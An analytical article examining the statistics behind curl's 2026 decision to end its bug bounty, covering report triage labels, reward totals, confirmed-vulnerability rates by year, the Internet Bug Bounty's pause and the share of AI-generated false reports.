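# The numbers behind curl's decision to end its bug bounty in 2026

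## curl, its bug bounty and the path of a report

curl is an open-source program for moving data across the internet. People run it as a command in a terminal, and programmers build its library, libcurl, into their own software so that the software can fetch web pages, upload files and so on. From April 2019 to 31 January 2026 the project ran a bug bounty, meaning that it offered money to anyone who reported a real security flaw in this code. It ended the offer because its small team was spending too much time on false reports, many of them written with AI.

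curl's code descends from httpget, a download tool of a little over 100 lines that a Brazilian student, Rafael Sagula, posted online on 11 November 1996. Daniel Stenberg, who still leads the project, found it within days and began emailing Sagula corrections, as he recalls in *30 years of Internet transfers with curl* (2026). His slides for a February 2026 talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, put curl at 180,000 lines by 1,400 authors, with one full-time employee.

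Nobody knows how many copies of curl exist. The project's online handbook gives a guess of more than twenty billion. Stenberg's more recent estimate is up to 30 billion, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), a report of the February talk for the news site LWN. The licence lets anyone redistribute the code without telling the project, so download counts are of little use. The team relies instead on chance sightings, such as an "about" box that mentions curl or a developer who writes in for help. It has found libcurl in phones, car entertainment systems, televisions, home routers, printers and games. Apple has shipped curl with every version of its desktop system since September 2001, and Microsoft includes it in Windows.

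That reach is the main reason a flaw in curl matters. The program has to process whatever a server sends back, and some servers are hostile. One flaw from 2023 could lead to a heap buffer overflow, in which incoming data spills into memory that the program is using for something else. It is listed as CVE-2023-38545 in CVE, the public international catalogue of known security flaws. Flaws are also slow to repair, because thousands of Windows applications use libcurl and many install their own copy. In August 2026 Stenberg described a meeting with IT staff at a large US power infrastructure company, who had found an outdated libcurl file on a Windows machine and wanted the curl team to upgrade it. He had to refuse, because only whoever built that copy could replace it safely.

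Security reports go to the front of the queue for the same reason. Stenberg wrote in his slides that they "trump all other activities", and the team has to look at each one to find out whether the claim is true.

### Why a volunteer project paid for flaws

A bug bounty pays researchers only if they find a flaw that the software's owner accepts; otherwise, their search goes unpaid. Large companies routinely run such schemes, and part of Stenberg's reasoning in 2019 was that curl was competing with other projects, some of them commercial, for the attention of people who look for flaws. The search can take a long time, and he thought even a modest reward would make them less likely to give up halfway.

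The project had little money to offer. *curl's bug bounty one year in*, Stenberg's review of the first twelve months, explains that no company owns curl and that its funds come from sponsors and donors through Open Collective, a service that holds money for such groups. Before 2019 the project had tried to rely on outside bounty schemes, with poor results. One well-known company promised to contribute to rewards and never did, according to Stenberg's 2021 post *curl joins the reborn IBB bug-bounty program*. The Internet Bug Bounty, a scheme covering software that much of the internet depends on, had paid small sums for two or three curl flaws.

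In 2019 curl set up its own programme on HackerOne, a commercial platform through which companies and projects receive and track security reports. In September 2021 a relaunched Internet Bug Bounty, funded by large companies, took over the payments. curl's security team remained the only judge of what counted as a vulnerability, so the figures from before and after the change rest on the same team's decisions.

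curl's *BUG BOUNTY*, the project's terms for the scheme, covered previously unreported security flaws in released versions. It excluded ordinary bugs and flaws in features that curl had marked as experimental and switched off by default. The team considered a reward only after it had fixed the flaw and announced it publicly, and the reporter then had twelve months to ask for the money. The amount depended on the flaw's severity, up to a maximum of $2,000 at the start and $10,000 in later years.

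Stenberg announced the programme on 22 April 2019 in a mailing-list message, *the curl hackerone bug bounty*. On 14 January 2026 he proposed ending it, in a change to the project's files. He stressed in heise online's *curl*, a German news report from that time, that the change was only a proposal. He published his explanation on 26 January and alerted the mailing list the same morning with *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*. The programme's last day was 31 January.

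### From submission to label

On the morning of 28 December 2023, someone filed a report titled "Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling". WebSocket is a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open between a program and a server. curl's support for it was then experimental, so the report could not earn a reward. *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, which Stenberg wrote in January 2024, describes how the report was handled that day.

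Like all reports, it arrived on HackerOne as a private thread, visible only to the sender and the security team. It looked good because the English was correct, it included a proposed fix, and the sender had a decent reputation score. Stenberg posted a standard acknowledgement. Nineteen minutes later, after reading the relevant code three times without finding the overflow, he asked where it was. The replies were full of invented details. That afternoon he closed the report as "not applicable".

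*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) puts curl's average time to a first answer at less than an hour. The security team then triages the report, deciding whether it describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. The team had seven members in 2025, all experienced curl maintainers, and three or four of them typically got involved in a report, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), the post in which Stenberg first publicly considered dropping the reward. They read the code, run any demonstration the reporter supplied, and ask questions. This can take hours or several days, and most reports go no further.

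A report can be factually right and still fail at this stage. The current disclosure policy on curl's website lists many things that the team does not regard as vulnerabilities, including small memory leaks, flaws in test code and problems that arise only when a programmer uses the library contrary to its documentation. Even a crash that a malicious server can trigger usually does not count as a vulnerability, on the argument that such a server can already do plenty of harm by stalling. Another project might use different criteria and count more vulnerabilities in the same reports.

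The outcome of triage is a label, and the published statistics are counts of these labels.

| Label | What the team found | Statistic it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A real security flaw, which curl published with a CVE number | The number of confirmed vulnerabilities; divided by all reports from the same period, the confirmed rate |
| Informative | An ordinary bug or other useful fact, but no vulnerability | The number of reports that helped without exposing a security flaw |
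| Not applicable | Neither a vulnerability nor a bug | The share of reports that were of no use |
| AI slop | A false report that the team judged to be AI-generated | The AI slop share |

The failure rate for curl's bug bounty reports depends on whether those classed as informative count as failures. In January 2024 Stenberg counted 415 reports since the start of the programme, of which 64 were confirmed and 77 were informative. The other 274, or 66%, were neither. Including the informative reports raises the failure rate to 85%.

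A report labelled AI slop can also have another label. The WebSocket report was closed as not applicable and is also on Stenberg's public list of AI slop, so adding the two categories together would count it twice. Anyone can check a "not applicable" finding by reading curl's code, but the "AI slop" label includes a guess about who or what wrote the text. Stenberg conceded that he did not know for sure whether a language model had produced the replies in this case.

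"Informative" is the loosest of the four labels. HackerOne's guide to its labels, *Report States*, defines it as valid information that requires no action, but curl has used it mostly for ordinary bugs, which do get fixed. HackerOne also applies it automatically to reports that have waited more than 30 days for details from the sender. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) sets out a further change. Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled less serious vulnerabilities in public on GitHub, and if one arrives on HackerOne, curl closes it there as informative. An informative report from that date on may well contain a real vulnerability, which makes the label hard to compare with earlier years.

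Headline statistics also tend to hide duplicate reports. When two people report the same flaw, the later report is normally closed as a duplicate. Even if it is accurate, it increases the total number of reports but not the number of confirmed vulnerabilities.

HackerOne also uses these labels to adjust the reporter's reputation score. A reporter gains seven points when the project fixes the flaw, gains none for a report labelled "informative" and loses five for one labelled "not applicable". Stenberg considered this a weak deterrent, since a newcomer with a bad score can open another account the next week.

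### From confirmed flaw to reward

For the small fraction of reports that survive triage, the team and the reporter agree on a severity. curl uses four grades:

- Low: the flaw is very hard or unlikely to exploit, for instance because it depends on exact timing or a rarely used option.
- Medium: exploiting it is less hard, but something else usually has to go wrong before it becomes serious.
- High: the flaw is a serious problem in itself, with real-world effects, and is not hard to trigger.
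- Critical: a remote attacker with no login can easily take over the system, on a popular platform with a common configuration and without the user doing anything.

Many organisations grade flaws with a numerical score called CVSS. The curl team refuses to because it believes the scores often misjudge how serious a problem is, and it uses its own scale instead. Stenberg counted in September 2025 that only two of about eighty vulnerabilities confirmed over roughly the previous five years had ranked above Medium, in the upper half of that scale.

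During the bounty years, the curl team handled fixes according to the severity of the flaw. It put fixes for Low and Medium flaws into curl's public code straight away, without mentioning that they concerned security. It kept fixes for High and Critical flaws private until about 48 hours before the next release, to give attackers less time to study them. Releases normally came every eight weeks. Before the release, the team wrote an advisory, a document that explains the flaw and lists the affected versions, and gave the flaw its CVE number. About a week before the release, it warned the makers of open-source operating systems.

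curl assigns those CVE numbers itself, because the CVE programme has authorised it to do so for its own software. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities is therefore a record of the curl team's judgements, and the team has occasionally changed its mind: it announced CVE-2019-15601 as a vulnerability and later withdrew it. There is some outside pressure in the other direction. A reporter who thinks that curl has wrongly turned down a real flaw can appeal within the CVE programme, and another body may then issue the number.

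On release day the team published the CVE entry, closed the HackerOne report and made the whole thread public. The reporter could claim a reward from the Internet Bug Bounty only after that, often weeks after the first message.

### The headline figures and their source

Over its lifetime, the programme paid out more than $100,000 and uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI slop.

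Nearly all the published figures come from Stenberg and the project's own records. When LWN or heise online prints a number, it is repeating what he told an audience or a reporter. Some of these figures can be checked, because curl's policy is to publish every report, including rejected ones, once the team has dealt with it. An outsider could recount the reports and match the confirmed ones against the CVE catalogue. The share of AI slop is harder to verify, because the text of a report rarely proves how its author produced it.

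The record is also less complete for February 2026. curl moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub when the bounty ended, and moved them back on 1 March. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg complains that the team could not publish rejected reports on GitHub or tag AI slop to count it later.

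## What the bounty paid and what it bought

The payout total of more than $100,000 covers all rewards paid to reporters from April 2019 onwards, whoever funded them. It excludes the team's working time and the sponsors' money that went to the curl project itself. The count of 87 vulnerabilities covers every report the team confirmed, including a few whose finders took no money.

Stenberg published both totals at irregular intervals. The averages below are simple divisions, and three of them start from a rounded sum.

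| Date | Paid to reporters | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | $1,400 | 6 | $233 |
| April 2024 | almost $80,000 | 69 | about $1,160 |
| October 2024 | $84,260 | 73, of which 69 earned a reward | about $1,220 per rewarded flaw |
| July 2025 | over $90,000 | 81 | about $1,110 |
| January 2026 | over $100,000 | 87 | about $1,150 |

The 2020 row comes from *curl's bug bounty one year in*, and the April 2024 row from a fifth-anniversary post that Stenberg wrote under his username, bagder. The October 2024 row comes from his post *curl bug-bounty stats*, the July 2025 row from *Death by a thousand slops*, and the last row from his explanation of the closure.

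October 2024 is the only date after the first year with an exact sum, and the only one with separate counts of confirmed and rewarded flaws. By then 73 flaws had been confirmed but only 69 rewarded, because some finders declined the money. The 69 in the April row is instead the number of vulnerabilities confirmed by then, rewarded or not. Dividing the October sum by 73 instead of 69 lowers the average from about $1,220 to about $1,150, so the apparent dip after October 2024 probably comes from rounding and from which count is used as the divisor, but the fivefold rise since 2020 is real.

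On any given date, some confirmed flaws had also not yet been paid for, because reporters could claim a reward only after the flaw was published. Under the current and earlier rules of the Internet Bug Bounty (HackerOne, 2026), staff met weekly to issue rewards, but only monthly by April 2025.

Readers can roughly check the October 2024 sum against curl's list of published flaws, which gives the reward for each one. From the start of the programme to October 2024, the list shows 38 rewarded flaws graded Medium or High, with rewards totalling $69,450. That leaves $14,810 for the other 31 rewarded flaws, an average of $478, which fits the "roughly 500 USD" that Stenberg gives for a Low one. Both sets of numbers come from curl, so the match is evidence of careful bookkeeping but not independent confirmation of the payments. The project's full data also includes two $100 rewards from October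 2018, which don't belong in this check because they predate the programme by half a year.

### How the rewards grew

curl's opening terms set a maximum of $500 for a Low flaw, $1,000 for Medium, $1,500 for High and $2,000 for Critical. The team paid much less than that at first. In June 2019 a High flaw, which let an attacker inject code into curl on Windows, earned its finder $200. Two Medium flaws that September earned $200 and $250. The project had only recently begun to receive donations, and it did not know how many people would turn up with valid claims.

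By mid-2020 the largest single reward was $700. Someone pointed out to Stenberg that Apple had just paid $100,000 for one flaw in its own products. He replied in *bug-bounty reward amounts in curl* that the project could give away only what it received, but donations were now coming in much faster than rewards were going out, so the team had agreed to raise the amounts. He wanted to pay more than $1,000 for even the least serious flaws and perhaps ten times as much for one rated High.

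The list of published flaws shows how far the team got:

| Flaw published | Reward for Medium | Reward for High |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $200 to $250 | $200 |
| 2020 | $400 to $900 | no High flaw |
| 2021 | $700 to $1,500 | $2,000 |
| January 2022 to May 2023 | $2,400 | no High flaw |
| September 2023 to January 2026 | $2,540 | $4,660 |

Rewards for Medium flaws rose about tenfold. Rewards for High flaws reached roughly half of what Stenberg had hoped for, and those for Low flaws never came near the $1,000 he wanted. A Low flaw that curl published in January 2026 earned $505, almost exactly the 2019 maximum for that grade.

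By then a Medium grade was worth five times as much as a Low one, and the curl team decided the grade. Stenberg said that the finder normally thought the flaw was several degrees worse than the team did. Agreeing on a grade could take a lot of argument, and sometimes the team imposed one against the finder's will. Researchers have other reasons to want a high grade, such as reputation, but the gap of about $2,000 between Low and Medium added to their motivation.

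### What kind of flaws the programme found

Only three of the 73 vulnerabilities confirmed by October 2024 were rated High, and none was rated Critical. The three were the Windows flaw of 2019, an error in how libcurl stored details of encrypted connections (2021), and the heap buffer overflow of 2023, CVE-2023-38545. curl's list of its most serious flaws includes no further High or Critical ones before the programme ended.

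Another 41 flaws published during the programme were Medium. The list does not separate bounty reports from flaws found in other ways. If all 44 Medium and High flaws came through the programme, the remaining 43 of the 87 were Low. Low flaws would then make up about half of those found through the bounty, though they accounted for only about a fifth of the money paid.

Stenberg noticed in 2024 that curl was getting more security reports than in the past, but that they were less severe. He attributed this mainly to more people looking harder, while the project introduced really bad flaws less often thanks to earlier reports and better safeguards. That explanation is plausible, and it makes the falling severity partly a sign of success. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how much danger the programme removed, because one flaw like the 2023 overflow may matter more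 than a dozen rated Low.

curl marks the flaws that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented, meaning a language that stops a program from reading or writing outside the memory set aside for it. Ten of the 44 Medium and High flaws carry that mark. Many of the others were mistakes of logic, such as skipping the check of a server's certificate (the file that proves its identity) when curl was built with one particular encryption library.

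Some of the flaws had been in curl for many years. CVE-2022-27774, which could make curl leak login details when a server redirected it, dated back to version 4.9. Since curl had reached version 7.4 by October 2000, the flaw was more than 21 years old when the project announced it in April 2022. CVE-2022-27778, which could make the curl tool delete the wrong file after an error, affected only one release.

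A few finders stumbled on a flaw while using curl, but more often they had put in serious work, according to *curl bug-bounty stats*. Some ran fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of odd or broken input, on code that curl's own fuzzers had tested less thoroughly. Others searched for coding patterns that had caused trouble before, or checked old fixes for gaps. The best knew both the protocols and the code and looked for mismatches between them.

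None of this shows how many of the 87 flaws were reported because of the money. The total covers everything confirmed while a reward was on offer, including flaws that somebody would have reported for nothing. The finders who declined payment are the clearest cases, but others may well have accepted the money even though they would have looked without it.

### Who earned the money

By October 2024 the 69 rewards had gone to 27 people. Harry Sintonen had earned $29,620 for 25 reports, more than a third of both the money and the rewarded reports. Hiroki Kurosawa came second with $9,800 for eight. The next three were Axel Chong with $7,680, Patrick Monnerat with $7,300 and a reporter called z2_ with $4,080.

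The five sums in the table in Stenberg's post total $58,480, or about 69% of everything paid by then, though the post doesn't include this total. The same five people received 44 of the 69 rewards. The other 22 people shared $25,780 from the remaining 25 rewards. None of them had more than two, so 19 must have had one each and three must have had two.

The typical recipient earned a bounty only once. Most of the confirmed flaws came from a handful of repeat reporters, and without Sintonen the number of rewarded flaws would have been 44. A record like that depends on how a few people choose to spend their time. None of them made much of a living from the bounty, and Sintonen's total averages around $5,400 a year.

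### Who supplied it

For the first two and a half years, the rewards were small and came from donations to curl. Finders received $13,550 in total for Medium and High flaws published up to mid-September 2021, just before the Internet Bug Bounty took over.

The Internet Bug Bounty gave 80% of each award to the finder and 20% to the project that had to fix the flaw, so Stenberg could write in 2024 that curl "actually earns money for every flaw". A $3,000 award meant $2,400 for the finder and $600 for curl. The amount on curl's list for Medium flaws in 2022 is $2,400, so the list seems to record only the finder's share.

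On that reading, finders received $66,060 for the Medium and High flaws published after the switch, and the project received about $16,500. The project's share was more than it had spent from its own donations on Medium and High flaws before the switch. Counting the early rewards for Low flaws would narrow the difference, but the project probably came close to breaking even on reward money over the life of the programme, and may have come out ahead.

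The cost of rewards therefore did not end the bounty. Rewards averaged about $15,000 a year across the whole period, and other companies paid for them in the last four years. The growing number of bad reports did not add to the cost of rewards, because a false report earned nothing. As late as October 2024 Stenberg called the programme "an absolute and undisputed success", and it is hard to disagree on the figures for money and flaws alone. Those figures leave out the work of dealing with reports that did not earn a reward.

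### The Internet Bug Bounty in 2026

Funding would soon have become a problem anyway, because the Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting new submissions on 27 March 2026, eight weeks after curl's programme closed. It had run since 2012 or 2013 (accounts differ) and had awarded more than $1.5 million to researchers, according to an InfoWorld report quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

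HackerOne, which runs the scheme, called this a pause. It said that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster and in more places, and that the balance between findings and open-source projects' capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". It wanted time to reconsider the incentives. Submissions already under way would still go through review and payment, and qualifying projects would keep free access to its platform, including the AI triage tools.

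Stenberg's complaint in January was that curl was receiving false reports. HackerOne was instead worried that real flaws were accumulating faster than volunteers could fix them, and a scheme that spent four-fifths of its money on discovery was adding to the backlog.

The pause ended rewards at other projects that did not want to stop them. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs on servers, had taken part since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project has no bounty budget of its own, so it kept accepting reports through HackerOne but could no longer pay for them. The project said it would reconsider if it found new funding.

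If curl had kept its bounty, it would have faced the same choice in late March: find another sponsor, pay from donations again or stop. Donations had comfortably covered the rewards in 2020, but a Medium flaw cost the project a few hundred dollars then, rather than $2,540. curl's new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, ended both the project's own rewards and its help for researchers seeking money for curl flaws from anyone else.

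## The share of reports that proved real

curl's 87 confirmed vulnerabilities came out of roughly 700 reports, so about 12% of all reports proved real. Stenberg's own figures for the share are above 15%, almost 13%, below 6% and below 5%. All of them can be correct, because each covers a different stretch of time.

The confirmed rate is the share of all reports from a given period that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities. By April 2024, the team had confirmed 69 of 439 reports, or 15.7%. The total includes duplicates, complaints about curl's website and reports of ordinary bugs that the team was glad to fix. A falling rate may mean that people are sending worse reports or that curl has fewer vulnerabilities left to find.

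### Running totals

In the early years Stenberg mostly published running totals, which count everything since April 2019.

| Date | Reports so far | Confirmed so far | Confirmed rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 112 | 6 | 5.4% |
| January 2024 | 415 | 64 | 15.4% |
| April 2024 | 439 | 69 | 15.7% |
| October 2024 | 477 | 73 | 15.3% |
| April 2025 | 520 | 78 | 15.0% |

The first row comes from *curl's bug bounty one year in*, and the April 2024 row comes from bagder's anniversary post. The October row comes from *curl bug-bounty stats*, which gives the rate as 15.4%, 0.1 percentage points too high. The last row comes from an update bagder posted after six years.

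The rate in the table is cumulative, so once it covers 400 or 500 reports, a bad half-year barely changes it. It stays between 15% and 16% from January 2024 to April 2025. The rate for the period between two rows, found by subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones, varied far more.

| Period | New reports | Newly confirmed | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to April 2020 | 112 | 6 | 5.4% |
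| April 2020 to April 2024 | 327 | 63 | 19.3% |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | 81 | 9 | 11.1% |

In January 2026, Stenberg wrote that the rate had been above 15% in earlier years. That figure is an average over a poor first year, four good years and a weaker year after them, and none of those three periods had a rate near 15%. Comparing it with the rate of below 5% in 2025 therefore compares an average over several years with a single bad year. Part of the drop had happened before 2025 began.

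Stenberg made the same comparison more loosely in a February 2026 talk. According to Brockmeier, he estimated that one report in six used to be a real security flaw and that the rate was now one in 20 or 30. One in six is 17%, slightly above the running total. One in 20 fits his counts for 2025, but one in 30 would mean only six confirmed reports that year, fewer than his other figures imply.

*High-Quality Chaos*, an April 2026 post on Stenberg's blog, puts the rate that spring at or above "the 2024 pre-AI level, meaning somewhere in the 15-16% range". If the 15–16% refers to 2024, it matches the cumulative rate published that year, but the rate for reports that arrived in 2024 was lower.

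### The calendar years 2024 and 2025

In November 2025 Stenberg began to break the reports down by year. He mentioned a new graph in progress in one of his weekly emails about curl, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2025*, and said that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was "lower than in many years". A week later he added the graph to curl's public dashboard and gave the figures in Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] November 28, 2025*. He gave the count for the full year in Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*, and the "below 5%" figure in his explanation of the closure on 26 January.

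| Period | Reports | Confirmed rate as Stenberg gave it | Confirmed reports this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 86 | almost 13% | 11 |
| 2025, to 28 November | 140 | below 6% | at most 8 |
| 2025, full year | 181 | below 5% | at most 9 |

The numbers in the last column are estimates calculated from his rounded percentages. For 2024 the count must be 11, since 10 confirmed reports would be 11.6% and 12 would be 14%. For 2025 the percentages give an upper limit. The most likely count as of 28 November is eight, because seven would have been exactly 5%, and that would put the full-year count at eight or nine.

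Reports came in faster late in 2025. The running totals suggest that only about 19 arrived before late April. By 18 September, according to Stenberg, the programme had received "almost 600" reports in total, which means a little under 100 had arrived that year. The remaining three and a half months brought about as many reports as the whole of 2024, and 41 of them arrived after 28 November. Another twenty arrived in the first sixteen days of 2026, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*.

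The confirmed rate changed much less over those months. It was already about 5% in early July, according to *Death by a thousand slops*, and was still close to that at the end of the year. The number of reports grew between when Stenberg first publicly considered dropping the reward and when he decided to do so, but their average quality stayed roughly as bad.

### Why the rate fell

The share of reports that proved real can fall because the team receives more reports or because it confirms fewer flaws, and both happened at different times. Averaging the years between the bounty's first anniversary and the end of 2023 gives a baseline.

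| Period | Reports per year | Confirmed per year | Confirmed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to December 2023 | about 82 | about 16 | 19% |
| 2024 | 86 | about 11 | 13% |
| 2025 | 181 | about 9 | 5% |

In 2024 the number of reports was almost the same as before, and the rate dropped because fewer of them were real. AI slop cannot explain much of the drop, because Stenberg counted only six such reports that year. Flaws may have become harder to find. In October 2024 Stenberg thought it had become "pretty hard to find a security problem in curl". The drop could also be chance. If flaws were found at random at an average rate of 16 a year, about one year in eight would bring 11 or fewer. The count also depended on whether the few people who repeatedly found flaws were looking at curl.

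The drop in 2025 was different because the number of reports more than doubled, from 86 to 181, while the number of real ones hardly changed. If curl had confirmed 11 flaws again, as in 2024, the rate would still have fallen to 6.1%. To keep the 2024 rate, the team would have had to confirm 23.

On these estimates, the rate fell by 7.8 percentage points, from 12.8% to 5.0%. Most of the fall came from the increase in reports, though the exact share depends on the order of the calculation. If the increase in reports is applied first, it lowers the rate by 6.7 points, or 86% of the fall. If the drop from 11 flaws to nine is applied first, the rate goes from 12.8% to 10.5%, and the extra reports account for the remaining 5.5 points, or 70%. If the true count for 2025 was eight flaws instead of nine, the extra reports account for between 58% and 80% of the fall.

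Curl received 95 more reports than in 2024, but those reports revealed about two fewer vulnerabilities. The programme it decided to end was still turning up real flaws at nearly the 2024 pace, though the team had to read twice as many reports to find them. The counts therefore don't show that skilled researchers had given up on curl, as the 5% rate alone might suggest.

The source of the extra reports is harder to establish. When Stenberg posted the yearly graph on social media in December 2025, one reader pointed out that the rise remained after subtracting the 35 reports marked as likely AI slop. Stenberg (2025) replied that slop was very hard to assess, and offered "just one theory", that many people probably believed what an AI had told them and then wrote the report in their own words. In his review of the year on daniel.haxx.se, *A curl 2025 review* (2025), he also wrote that reports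 without obvious signs of AI had become significantly worse.

According to the same review, companies with new AI-powered code analysers, mainly ZeroPath and Aisle Research, began sending curl lists of possible defects during 2025, and the project fixed several hundred bugs as a result. Some of those bugs may have been flaws that a bounty hunter would otherwise have reported, which could explain the slightly lower number of real finds. Nobody has counted them, and a difference of two flaws is small enough to need no special explanation.

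### The first year was just as bad

The programme's first twelve months resembled 2025. In that time curl confirmed 6 of 112 reports, or 5.4%. It received more reports than in any other year before 2025, and the years in between averaged about 82. Yet Stenberg responded to that first year by promising higher rewards.

He estimated that the team quickly dismissed around 80% of that year's reports because they concerned things the rules excluded. Many people reported that anyone could edit curl's wiki, which is meant to be publicly editable. Others reported which web server the project used or complained about its email settings. Some had clearly run an automatic scanner and submitted the output.

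Without those reports, about 22 remain, and six confirmed flaws among them would be a rate of 27%. The 80% estimate is rough, so this rate could be several points too high or too low. Still, it suggests that people who had read the rules and looked at curl's code were often right. No comparable figure exists for 2025, because Stenberg's yearly counts don't separate reports outside the rules from false claims about the code.

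Submissions were most frequent just after the bounty's launch and dropped significantly over the year, and Stenberg concluded that there was "not really a tsunami coming". In 2025, by contrast, submissions rose from month to month and were still rising in January 2026.

A single year's rate can predict little about later years, as 2020 shows. At the time of that year's review, curl had not published a vulnerability for 225 days, so most of the six real finds, and perhaps all of them, dated from the programme's first five months. Stenberg thought the quiet period might mean curl was getting safer, but warned that more flaws surely remained. The team confirmed another 63 flaws over the next four years.

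A valid-report rate of about 5% was not enough by itself to end the programme. curl had kept the programme going through an earlier year with a similar rate, in which the bad reports were easy to recognise and became rarer. By 2025 a false report could take the team hours to disprove, and there were more of them every month.

### Do the yearly counts add up to 87?

Stenberg had counted 64 confirmed vulnerabilities by the start of January 2024. Adding 11 for 2024 and nine for 2025 gives 84, three short of the final total of 87.

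Real flaws reported in January 2026 might explain some of the difference, but most of it existed by July 2025. The total was then 81, six more than the 75 that the yearly figures imply for the end of 2024. At about two reports a week, curl had received perhaps 55 that year by early July, and 5% of those is only about three.

A more likely cause is late confirmation. The yearly graph seems to count each flaw in the year it was reported, while a running total counts it once the team confirms it. The total rose by five between early January and late April 2024, although only 24 new reports came in, and some of those five flaws may have been reported at the end of 2023. If three of them were, the figures fit, with 67 flaws from reports up to the end of 2023, 78 up to the end of 2024 and 87 when the bounty closed. They would still be off by one in April 2025, when the total of 78 already included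 CVE-2025-0725, a flaw reported that January.

If the three missing flaws belong to 2025 instead, that year had 12 confirmed reports and a rate of 6.6%, so "below 5%" would be wrong. Confirmed reports would have risen from 11 the year before, and the whole drop in the rate would come from the increase in total reports.

The exact numbers are in the data behind the dashboard's yearly graph. According to *One hundred curl graphs* on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg uses open scripts to draw the graphs from public sources, including the HackerOne reports, and anyone can still get most of the data by changing the ending of a graph's address from .svg to .csv.

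### What can distort the rate

Reports still undecided on the day of the count lower the share slightly, because they are included in the total but cannot yet be counted as confirmed. There was one such report in October 2024 and none in April 2025. The team took a median of 36 hours to confirm that a report described a real flaw. Stenberg published the "below 5%" figure almost four weeks after the end of 2025, so the team should have decided nearly all of that year's reports by then.

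Publication dates cause more trouble, particularly for outsiders who calculate the rate from the CVE catalogue, because a confirmed flaw appears there only with the next curl release. On 2 January 2026 Stenberg had six vulnerabilities due to be published with a release the following week, and at least some of them must have come from reports sent in 2025. The project's own table, *CVEs*, shows when each flaw was published but not when it was reported.

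curl published nine CVEs in 2025, and about nine of the reports it received that year proved real, but they are not the same nine. The published CVEs may include flaws reported in late 2024, and they exclude those of the six still unpublished in January that had been reported in 2025.

Some flaws also reached curl outside the bounty. The project published nine CVEs in 2025 and had six more ready for early January, but the programme's total grew by only 14 between October 2024 and January 2026. At least one of these 15 CVEs therefore probably came by another route, such as the AI analysers or the team's own work. Such flaws appear in the CVE catalogue but in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the confirmed rate. The rate also leaves out reports sent by email. curl's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people not to email reports because the team loses track of them, so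 probably no count of emailed reports exists.

The rate also leaves out reports that weren't vulnerabilities but led curl to fix a bug. By April 2025 the team had labelled 104 reports as informative. Together with the 78 confirmed flaws, they made up 35% of all reports, almost the same as the 34% in January 2024. In the twelve months to April 2025, the confirmed rate was down to 11%, but a third of the new reports were either confirmed or informative. Stenberg's emails from November and January don't include this count for the rest of 2025. In the second week of January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours. None was a vulnerability, but some described what he called "true and proper bugs".

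All the counts of real flaws are small, so the decision on a single report can noticeably change a year's percentage. One more confirmed report would have raised the 2024 rate by 1.2 points and the 2025 rate by about half a point. With ten confirmed reports instead of nine, the 2025 rate would have been 5.5%, and Stenberg could not accurately have written "below 5%".

A candidate for the tenth came in December 2025, when curl fixed a mistake in how it checked the certificates of servers whose names began with a dot. Such names are illegal in the internet's normal naming system, so an attack would have needed several unlikely conditions. The team judged the risk "lower than LOW" and gave the bug no CVE number. The reporter disagreed and in February 2026 appealed to MITRE, which had the final say. MITRE sided with curl in June, after asking it for the same explanation three times, as a post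 in daniel.haxx.se's *Category Archives* describes.

The team has since raised its threshold. In autumn 2026 Stenberg wrote that he personally aimed to reject more reports of flaws that would not hurt any real user. A November post in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives* (2026) confirms that the project now has "higher requirements" for calling something a vulnerability. A report that counted as real in 2021 might therefore be rejected today, and the confirmed rate for late 2026 would be somewhat lower than an earlier one even if the reports were equally good.

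## How many reports were AI slop

By 28 November 2025, the curl team had labelled 28 of that year's 140 reports as AI slop, or 20%. In 2024 it labelled 6 of 86, or 7%. These reports were too few to explain the fall in the confirmed rate, which roughly halved between the two years even when they are excluded. Stenberg suspected that AI was also behind many of the other false reports, but had no reliable way to count them.

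### What the term covers

For curl, a report is AI slop only if it is both AI-generated and false. In *ignore the slop*, a 2026 post, Stenberg reserves the word for AI-made content that is wrong, misleading or otherwise bad, and disagrees with people who use it for anything made with AI. An accurate report found with an AI tool is not slop, even if it is long-winded. He also wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that he did not object to people with weak English using AI to translate or phrase a report.

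People also send false reports without using AI. Stenberg's slides from February 2026 give examples under the heading "Stupidity is not AI exclusive". Some reporters announce that they have found a git repository, which stores a project's source code, though curl's is public. Others complain that curl can read local files through addresses beginning with `file://`, which are meant for reading local files.

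A false report is hard to classify when the person who sent it relied on AI but hid it or rewrote the answer in their own words. *Death by a thousand slops* uses "human slop" for bad reports that the team could not immediately identify as AI-made, though it often had suspicions. That category mixes people's own mistakes with mistakes they copied from a chatbot, and the AI slop count excludes these reports.

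### How the team decided

The security team itself labeled reports as AI slop, after checking the claim and looking at how the report was written. To help with this, Stenberg announced in May 2025 that everyone reporting a flaw to curl on HackerOne would have to state whether they had used AI (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Anyone who said yes could expect follow-up questions to check that a person understood the claim. Brockmeier writes that the question worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI.

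That left the text itself. The slides list the signs that Stenberg looked for in a first message:

- excessive politeness and English without typos
- a title with capital letters on most words
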